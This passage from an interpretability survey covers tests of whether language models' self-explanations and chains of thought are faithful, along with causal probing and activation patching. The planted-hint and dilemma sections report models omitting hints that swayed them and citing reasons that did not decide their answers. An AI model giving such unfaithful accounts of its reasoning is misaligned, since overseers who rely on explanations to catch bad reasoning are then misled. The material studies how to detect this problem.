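A follow-up by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, covered 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Companies often withhold their models' probabilities, so the paper introduced the phi-CCT, a simpler version of the CCT that doesn't need them. It measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the insertion and whether the answer changed at all. For the five insertions in the table, the phi-CCT is 0.41. Across all the experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original Counterfactual Test accounted for 6%.

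Larger models scored higher. Models trained to follow instructions did not clearly score higher than models that only imitated human explanations, and the two kinds differed largely in how long their explanations were. A longer explanation mentions more of the words that affected the answer, but also more words that didn't.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that the improvement with size could occur without models describing their own reasoning. If there is one natural way to solve a problem, a capable model will probably solve it that way, and an explanation that merely sounds human will mention the right words. In that case, the improvement would offer little reassurance to anyone who wants to use explanations to catch a model reasoning in ways people would not approve of.

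These tests also detect mentions crudely. They miss synonyms and would count "this detail is irrelevant" as a mention. And if the sentence already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting a second may barely change the probabilities, even if the model uses both.

Another approach is to have the model propose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a preprint, had models rewrite an input so that their own answer would change, and checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, while the edits stayed close to the original text.

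### Planted hints

People would want to know if a chatbot chose an answer because the user seemed to prefer it, though few need to know whether the word "joyous" swayed it. Planted-hint tests deliberately put this first kind of influence into the prompt. They drew wide attention after Miles Turpin and colleagues published results in 2023.

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. A second model then reads the chain of thought in each case and judges whether it mentions the hint.

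*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking it. At least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint, and for metadata and black squares close to 100% did not. Two larger models left out the hint only somewhat less often, with a lowest rate of 65%.

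When Zaman and Srivastava labelled a sample by hand, only 36% of the mentions reported by the judge in this experiment were real, and the judge found only 31% of the real ones. The overall rates may still be about right because the false mentions and missed mentions nearly cancel out, but the judge's labels for individual chains of thought are unreliable.

Models can learn to report hints that influence their answers. In the preprint *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave models questions containing hints. A second model read each chain of thought and predicted what the answer would have been without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence. Training then made the rewritten version more likely and the old one less likely. The method does not penalise a model for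 following a hint, as long as its reasoning reports the hint's influence.

In one example, the prompt asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and added that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, reasoned that taking a donut is a minor matter, and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically consider the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. Without the stated opinion it answered yes. Because the earlier reasoning mentioned the opinion, it might well have passed a simple search for the hint, even though it didn't give the opinion as a reason for the answer.

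Hase and Potts score a model by how well the simulator detects the influence of hints:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly left alone)

Training raised this score by 35 points. For sentence pairs like the one about the horses, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

The gain was much smaller on general benchmark questions without hints. Here the simulator had to predict answers to variants of a question, such as one that asked about the least of something instead of the most. Training improved the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, this gain came from the answers becoming more predictable, with no extra help from the reasoning.

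Learning to report hints did not improve predictions on the general questions, and training on the general questions did not help with hints. The method also helped little with hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. The score for those rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to explain themselves better in general. However, when Karvonen and colleagues trained models on measured edits, the training did carry over to planted hints.

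### Evidence that self-explanations help prediction

Newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided the problem by using real records, such as descriptions of heart patients. A model gave its answer for one patient and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, who differed in at most two respects, with and without the explanation. The measure is the uplift described earlier, divided by the most it could have been:

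normalised gain = uplift / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with gains of 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% is often impossible because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that perfect predictions would have yielded a gain of 78%; they measured 36%. Gains also varied by topic, averaging 43% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a preprint, made a similar comparison with human participants as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

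An explanation might help because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. If so, that knowledge contributes little, because the replacement explanations still produced gains of 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit apparently comes from reasons that any good model would give, which fits the less favorable reading of the results on model size. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage from self-knowledge when models predicted the effects of edits, although that is a different task from writing an explanation.

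### Omitted, false or incomplete

When a hint changes a model's answer and the model's explanation doesn't mention the hint, the test shows that the explanation omits a cause. The reasons it does give could be false, or they could be real but incomplete, so this result alone doesn't justify calling the explanation false, as people often do.

To show that a stated reason is false, we need a case where the model's answer differs from the one the reason would lead to. Mayne and colleagues found a likely example in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle would have kept the car straight in both versions, so it can't be what decided the answers. Each version got only one reply, so random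 variation could explain the switch, but Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question. Across the models, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

A true but incomplete explanation gives a reason that really does affect the answer and leaves out another that also does. Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests often mistake this for unfaithfulness, since a short text can't report everything that influenced a large network. They support this by separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads a given question followed by a given chain of thought. Then

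direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

The "hinted reasoning" is the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the written reasoning, which was not just added after the answer was settled. This doesn't establish that the reasons given were true, because a chain of thought that ends by stating the hinted answer could raise that answer's probability whatever came before.

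Zaman and Srivastava also drew many replies to the same question and counted how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 replies, the rate for Google's small Gemma 3 model was nearly 90%. They infer from this that the model usually leaves the hint out for lack of room. But drawing many replies could produce a high rate even if each one rarely mentioned the hint. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue against this explanation because the rate hardly rose with more replies for the metadata and black squares, but the same would happen if each reply had a very low chance of mentioning those hints.

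Testing the stated reason directly is usually more informative. Suppose a hint has moved a model from answer A to answer B, and its reasoning cites a fact in the question without mentioning the hint. The researcher can keep the hint and change the fact. If the model then abandons B, the fact mattered and the explanation was incomplete. If the model stays with B, the fact was not needed, although the model may still have used it alongside a hint that was sufficient by itself. Someone using explanations to watch for bad behaviour may not need to know whether the fact mattered, since an explanation that omits the hint has already failed to reveal what they were looking for.

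### Testing the tests

These tests are hard to check because nobody knows a model's real reasons in advance. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this by giving models known reasons, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. They edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. "Because Berlin is the capital" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

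A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The share of pairs in which it does so is its diagnosticity, and random scores would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava made most of their edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and wrote the explanations to match. They then tried seven tests on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the tests alter the chain of thought. Rewording it should leave the answer alone if the reasoning is faithful, whereas cutting it short, adding mistakes or replacing it with three dots should affect the answer. Another, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation. The table gives the results for chains of thought on three of the four tasks:

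| Test | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step: Qwen | Multi-step: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Cutting short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Three dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

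Rewording was the most reliable test. It beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight combinations of task and model, but never by much. Replacing the reasoning with three dots worked well for Qwen on questions about simple facts, but did worse than chance for Gemma on the same questions. No test significantly beat chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

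The Counterfactual Test scored zero in all eight combinations, and a version of simulatability never exceeded 0.08. These figures overstate the tests' weakness because both give coarse scores. The two explanations in a pair therefore often tie, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. An explanation written in advance is also unlikely to contain a random word inserted later, so the Counterfactual Test had little chance of telling the two explanations apart. When Zaman and Srivastava compared yes/no and graded versions of the four tests that alter the reasoning, the graded versions always did better. That supports the CCT's use of probabilities, although the CCT was not among the seven tests.

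The fourth task, which used analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France", produced the highest score, 0.94 for CC-SHAP on Gemma, but this result is also the least trustworthy. If an edit has worked, the model should usually assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This happened less than half the time on the analogies, so the explanations that Zaman and Srivastava labelled as faithful may not have been faithful.

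## Changing what a representation encodes with causal probes

One explanation of how a model handles "The keys near the cabinet" is that its internal states encode a plural subject and that the model uses this encoding. Tests on prompts and written reasons don't examine this explanation. Causal probing tests it by using a probe to edit the encoding. The edit can't be better than the probe, so the first step is to check the probe.

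### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can succeed by memorising. The word "keys" is always plural, so a probe that can recognise the word can learn its label without reading any general encoding of number. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much of this a probe can do. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same in every sentence. If "keys" happens to draw "singular", it counts as singular everywhere. No grammatical knowledge predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Then

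probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The larger probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags therefore probably comes from its greater capacity, not from information in ELMo that the linear probe missed. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units widened the gap to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

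The control task can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but the gap between real and control accuracy was wider on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise. This is a weakness in the method, because a high control score may reflect the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. Its own probe did well on random tags, although other results suggested that the probe was selective.

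Researchers still use the idea, often with a control designed to test for the shortcut they suspect. In the preprint *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes could have scored well just by detecting how early in a chain of thought a state came from, so the control shuffled the labels among states from the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control probes, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

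A probe that passes such a control has found something in the representation, but the model may not use it. Another preprint, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), describes a probe that was at least 99.9% accurate on certain layers of the model BAGEL. But edits along the directions found in those layers did not have the selective effect the researchers were looking for.

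### How the edits work

Causal probing has four steps:

1. Train a probe to predict the property from the states at one layer and position.
2. Run the model on a sentence up to that layer, and use the probe to compute an altered state that either lacks the property or has the opposite value.
3. Put the altered state in place of the original and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the outputs with and without the edit, for example by the change in the logit difference between "are" and "is".

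The methods differ in the second step. Suppose a state has only two numbers, r = (1, −2), and a linear probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score is w · r = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Positive scores mean singular, so the probe classifies this state as plural.

**INLP.** Iterative nullspace projection, from *Null It Out* (2020), removes the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction:

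erased state = r − (w · r)w

In this example, that gives (1.6, −1.2), whose score is zero. One removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can often predict the property from another direction. INLP trains a new probe on the erased states, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common value.

**RLACE.** *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) searches for the best directions to remove as a set. It alternates between training a predictor to recover the property and changing the projection to make the predictor fail. If P is a projection that removes k directions, and θ is the predictor's weights, the method looks for

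min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(label, θ · Pr)

Searching over exact projections is difficult. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) explains that the method instead searches a larger, smoother set that includes them. The method then converts the result into an exact projection.

**AlterRep.** This method, from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), begins with INLP's erased state and then pushes it to the chosen side of the probe's boundary. To make a state singular,

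altered state = erased state + α|w · r|w

where α sets the strength. For a plural state the plus becomes a minus, and with several INLP probes the method adds one such term for each.

**Gradient-based edits** usually rely on a nonlinear probe, which has no single direction to remove. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the state would shift the probe's prediction towards the new value. It then moves each number in that direction by the same amount, ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time, but keeps every number within ε of its starting value.

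These are the results for the two-number state, with a linear probe throughout and its constant b set to zero:

| Edit | New state | Probe's score | P(singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | −1 | 27% |
| One INLP removal | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 50% |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 | 73% |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | (4, 2) | 4 | 98% |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 60% |

Moving a state to the other side of the probe's boundary allows a more specific prediction than erasing the property does. AlterRep's original test used sentences about a skater whom some officers love. The main verb should agree with the singular "skater", not the plural "officers". If the model uses an encoding of where the relative clause ends, changing the state at the verb's position to encode that it is inside the clause should push the model towards a plural verb. If the encoding is erased instead, we can predict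 only that the model will do worse.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which properties BERT needs when it fills in a masked word. They erased one property at a time from BERT's final states and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Removing any part of a state might do harm, so they also removed the same number of random directions. Four of their six properties give a clear comparison:

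| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right, no edit | Words right, property erased | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
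| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The probes identified the start of a phrase about as accurately as the part of speech. But erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 points, while erasing information about the start of a phrase lowered it by less than one. Without part-of-speech information, accuracy on determiners, such as "the", dropped from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns dropped only from 43% to 34%. This difference is expected, because knowing that a word is a noun leaves many more possible words than knowing that it is a determiner.

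The random control becomes uninformative when the edit removes nearly all of a representation's directions. In a version of the experiment where BERT could see the word it had to predict, erasing each word's grammatical role required removing 738 of the 768 directions. Accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%. This comparison gives little support to Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical roles matter for word prediction.

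They also checked whether accuracy had dropped because of the loss of the property itself. They gave the model the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output stage, and accuracy rose to 66%, higher than before the edit. The label is evidently enough to make up for the damage. But the correct part of speech of a hidden word is useful information that BERT never had, so it could also make up for damage to other properties.

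### Damage to correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that amnesic probing can lead researchers to conclude that a model uses a property when it doesn't. They imagine a classifier that predicts people's professions from a state with two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, but uses only the first. If profession and gender are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender will probably give some weight to the profession number too.

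Suppose the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) when it should be (0, 1). Two people of the same profession but different genders have the states (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projection turns these into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The first numbers, which encode profession, now have opposite signs, so the edit meant to remove gender has made the classifier sensitive to it, and the two people are assigned different professions.

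Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe may use profession even when the gender number alone predicts gender perfectly. A common way to train a classifier is to make the gap between the two groups as wide as possible. If profession helps push apart the cases nearest the boundary, the probe will use it, although this can't improve its accuracy.

To test this on real text, they trained classifiers only on examples where the unwanted property had a single value, so the property could not help the classifiers tell those examples apart. Erasing it should then leave their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Repeated INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP. The accuracy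 of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. In each case, someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the property.

Stopping the erasure early is not a safe remedy. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the unwanted property was sentence length. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing the length moved its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure.

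The objection is serious for amnesic probing because removing random directions can't detect this problem. The probe's directions do more damage than random ones because they contain other useful information. Balancing the probe's training data should help when the researcher knows which properties are correlated. The contradiction classifier did not collapse when the labels were uncorrelated, but on the synthetic task, enough rounds of INLP destroyed the classifier even with uncorrelated labels.

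### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A researcher can measure the quality of an edit directly instead of inferring it from the model's behaviour. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) do this with validation probes, which play no part in the edit. One probe measures whether the edit changed the target property, and another measures whether a different property stayed the same.

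If the edit is meant to give the property a new value, the goal is for the validation probe to assign that value a probability of 1. Using the total variation distance (TVD) from the test of inserted words,

completeness of a change = 1 − TVD(probabilities after the edit, goal)

If the edit is meant to erase a property with k possible values, the goal is an even split between them, and

completeness of a removal = 1 − k/(k − 1) × TVD(probabilities after the edit, even split)

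Suppose a researcher erases grammatical number and the validation probe still gives plural a probability of 0.9 and singular 0.1. The TVD from an even split is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. Number has two values, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

For a property that the edit should leave alone,

selectivity = 1 − TVD(probabilities after the edit, probabilities before) / largest TVD possible from that starting point

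Selectivity here describes an edit and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is the gap in a probe's accuracy between two tasks. Suppose the validation probe's probability that the nearby noun, "cabinet", is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The TVD is then 0.2. The largest possible TVD is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

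reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

When the probe's initial prediction is certain, an edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0. Its reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences in which it had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject. The other property was the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb, such as "cabinet". They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes used for editing, another 40% for the validation probes, and the rest for testing. They balanced the validation data so that the two properties were independent. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number might have relied partly on the nearby noun,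 the problem Kumar and colleagues describe. On unedited final-layer states, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the nearby noun.

These are the final-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes the value | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | changes the value | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
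| AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks) | changes the value | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | changes the value | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | removes the property | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | removes the property | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

AlterRep's reliability is 2 × 1.0000 × 0.7162 / 1.7162, or 0.835. INLP's is 2 × 0.3308 × 0.7792 / 1.1100, or 0.464. INLP disturbs the nearby noun slightly less than AlterRep does, but it is less reliable overall because its completeness is only 0.3308.

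Every method has a setting for its strength. A stronger edit generally changes more of the target but also does more damage elsewhere, and no setting gives a perfect score on both measures. Researchers who report only one strength can therefore make a method look thorough or careful, depending on which strength they choose.

The best method also depends on the layer. Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM at layer 4 gave the best results overall. Information about number has to be available to a linear output stage by the last layer, but Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode it nonlinearly in its early layers. If so, evidence that a property is encoded linearly in the final layer may not hold for earlier ones.

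The more reliable methods generally had more effect on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most strengths. Canby and colleagues see this pattern as support for their measure of reliability. Part of it would arise anyway, because reversing the grammatical number should lower accuracy more than removing it.

### What a state without number would look like

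INLP and RLACE have low completeness, which may be because they leave information about number in the state or because the validation probes are inaccurate on erased states. In this comparison, AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP and differs only in where it moves the state afterwards, so the quality of the probes they share can't explain the difference in completeness between them.

Changing the subject's number in a representation has an obvious counterpart in the input, changing "boy" to "boys", but erasing the number has none. Canby and colleagues point out that no English noun lacks number. A word like "sheep" can be singular or plural, but a model may represent an uncertain number quite differently from no number at all. Researchers therefore have no sentence they can run through the model to see what its representation should look like after the number is erased.

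This affects not only the model but also the validation probes, which were trained on ordinary states, each from a sentence with a singular or plural subject. When a probe assigns plural a probability of 0.9 on an erased state, the state may still encode the plural, or the probe may be responding unpredictably to a kind of input it never saw in training. Training the probe on erased states wouldn't solve the problem, because it could then learn to recover traces of number that the original model cannot use.

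Some evidence suggests that the erased states still contain number. Canby and colleagues mostly used nonlinear validation probes, and the completeness of INLP and RLACE rose when they switched to linear ones. Both methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear probe may be detecting what they left behind. This doesn't show how much of the low score comes from the unfamiliar states.

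Newer methods make removal less disruptive. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and preserved more of the relationships between words. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the series of trained probes with a formula for the removal that changes the states least on average. Both methods edit the model's states, so neither produces a real sentence whose subject has no grammatical number.

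### HDMI

Probes can also be the wrong guide to an edit, because the boundary that a probe learns may differ from the one that matters to the model. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, a preprint, avoid using a probe for the edit. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), follows the gradient of the model's own logit difference. At the final layer, each step is

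new state = old state + α(u(are) − u(is))

where u(are) and u(is) are the weights that the model uses to compute the two words' logits, and α is the step size. The subtraction matters because the two words have similar uses. A step that aims only to raise the logit of "are" may raise "is" by even more. When Khorasani and colleagues left out the subtraction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

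The HDMI experiments used the same kind of agreement sentences and the same measures as Canby and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HDMI's reliability was 0.872, compared with 0.774 for AlterRep, the next best method. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was 0.892, compared with 0.610 for FGSM. But on one set of sentences from CausalGym, a collection of grammar tests, HDMI scored 0.635 on Llama while FGSM scored 0.958. Some of the other methods were also at a disadvantage on Pythia, where the probes they relied on were sometimes only about 70% accurate.

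These scores don't show that either model uses an encoding of number. HDMI chooses its direction to raise the logit of "are" relative to "is" at the final layer, so it is bound to do this even in a network that has no encoding of number. Khorasani and colleagues judge the edits only by validation probes, so they show only that a separate probe also classifies a state pushed towards "are" as plural, and that the state mostly keeps the number of the nearby noun. That makes HDMI a promising way to control a model's output, but an edit chosen without reference to the answer provides much better evidence for testing an explanation.

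### Reading a null result and a large effect

If a researcher edits the subject's number in BERT's representation and BERT still prefers "are", the researcher should check the edit's completeness, preferably with a nonlinear validation probe, before concluding that BERT doesn't use number there. A removal with a completeness of 0.33 may leave much of the number information available to the model. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a preprint, makes a similar point about removing one direction in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

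Even a complete edit can have no effect if later layers recover the property from somewhere else. When Elazar and colleagues let BERT see the word but erased its part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Editing several positions at once makes such recovery harder. A null result may also mean only that the edit was too weak, so it helps to show that the same method changes the answer at some other layer. Lasri and colleagues had this check, because erasing number at the noun in earlier layers did harm BERT's choice of verb.

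If an edit has a large effect, the researcher should compare it with the effect of an equally large change in random directions, and measure selectivity for every correlated property that might affect the answer. Canby and colleagues measured only one such property, so AlterRep could have damaged others despite its score of 0.716. Kumar and colleagues also recommend running the edit on a model known not to use the property. If that model's behaviour also changes, the original effect is poor evidence that the first model uses the property.

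The kind of change in a model's choices matters as well as its size. General damage to a state might reduce accuracy on a two-way choice to 50%, but it is unlikely to make the model choose the wrong verb almost every time. Hao and Linzen's edit reversed most of BERT's choices, which is more convincing than a fall to chance would have been. But the edit may have changed more than the subject's number, and BERT may never produce such a state on its own. Copying a state from a real run on "The key near the cabinet" at least ensures that the model can produce the replacement.

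## Swapping internal states between two runs

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an internal state with one copied from another run of the same network. To test whether BERT's state at "keys" carries the number that decides the verb, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the source sentence, "The key near the cabinet", and save its internal states.
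2. Run it on the base sentence, "The keys near the cabinet", and record the logit difference between "are" and "is".
3. Run the base again, overwrite the state at one layer and position with the saved state from the same place, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat for other locations and other pairs of sentences.

Some pairs of sentences produce much larger logit differences than others. To make them comparable, researchers divide the effect of the swap by the effect of replacing the whole input:

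recovery = (patched difference − base difference) / (source difference − base difference)

Suppose the logit difference is 2 for the base and −3 for the source, and the swap changes the base's difference to −1. Recovery is (−1 − 2)/(−3 − 2), or 0.6, so swapping one state moved the logit difference 60% as far as changing the sentence does. A recovery of 0 means the swap left the logit difference unchanged.

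The score can also fall below 0 or above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 on a similar measure for one set of selected features, whose logit difference far exceeded the full model's. The score becomes unstable when the model gives nearly the same logit difference for both sentences, because the denominator is then close to zero.

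### Pairs and locations

The choice of prompt pair determines what the test can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the states that represent the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version finds those that represent the language. An important state won't show up if it matters equally in both runs. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart in the other run.

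Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole states and then moving to smaller parts, such as single neurons or attention heads. (Each attention layer has several heads, which draw on other positions separately.) Path patching is even narrower because it lets a changed part affect only one chosen later part. This shows whether the first part acts on the second directly or through something in between.

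High recovery in a late layer may mean very little. If the researcher copies the final state at the verb's position, recovery must be 1, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. The copied state includes the result of everything the earlier layers did in the source run.

Swapping several layers at once can also exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL completes facts. When they swapped five neighbouring layers together, the largest effect was 1.75 times the largest sum of five effects from swapping layers one at a time.

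### The direction of the swap

Researchers often call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean state.

Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two directions can disagree. Suppose part C of a network produces the right answer using parts A and B. These are the single swaps that have an effect:

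| How C works | Clean state into corrupted run | Corrupted state into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B or C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B or C | C only |

In the first row, restoring A has no effect because B is still corrupted. In the second row, corrupting A has no effect because B is still clean. A researcher who tries only one direction could miss two of the three parts.

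### Replacement values and output measures

Instead of taking the replacement from a matched prompt, researchers can ablate a part (remove its contribution) by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a May 2026 preprint, calls zero an arbitrary choice because it has no special meaning in the network.

Another method creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors for key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. In GPT-2 XL, the layers' importance for recalling facts peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but this peak largely disappeared when they swapped words.

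Noise may disrupt the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda examined this using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Some of the model's attention heads attend to the correct name and copy it. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention, but with noise they gave the two names 26% and 21%. When the names' roles were reversed instead, the heads kept their usual pattern and attended to the name that was now correct. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words rather than adding noise where possible.

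The choice of output measure also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability can also hide parts of the model that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the sentence, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, so no swap could lower it much further. Using the logit difference, they still found two heads that lower the right answer's score.

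Both papers favour the logit difference, but it can mislead as well. If the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, a swap that merely damages the network may reduce its confidence in that answer and so appear to restore the right one. Looking at each word's logit separately helps catch this.

### Causal abstraction

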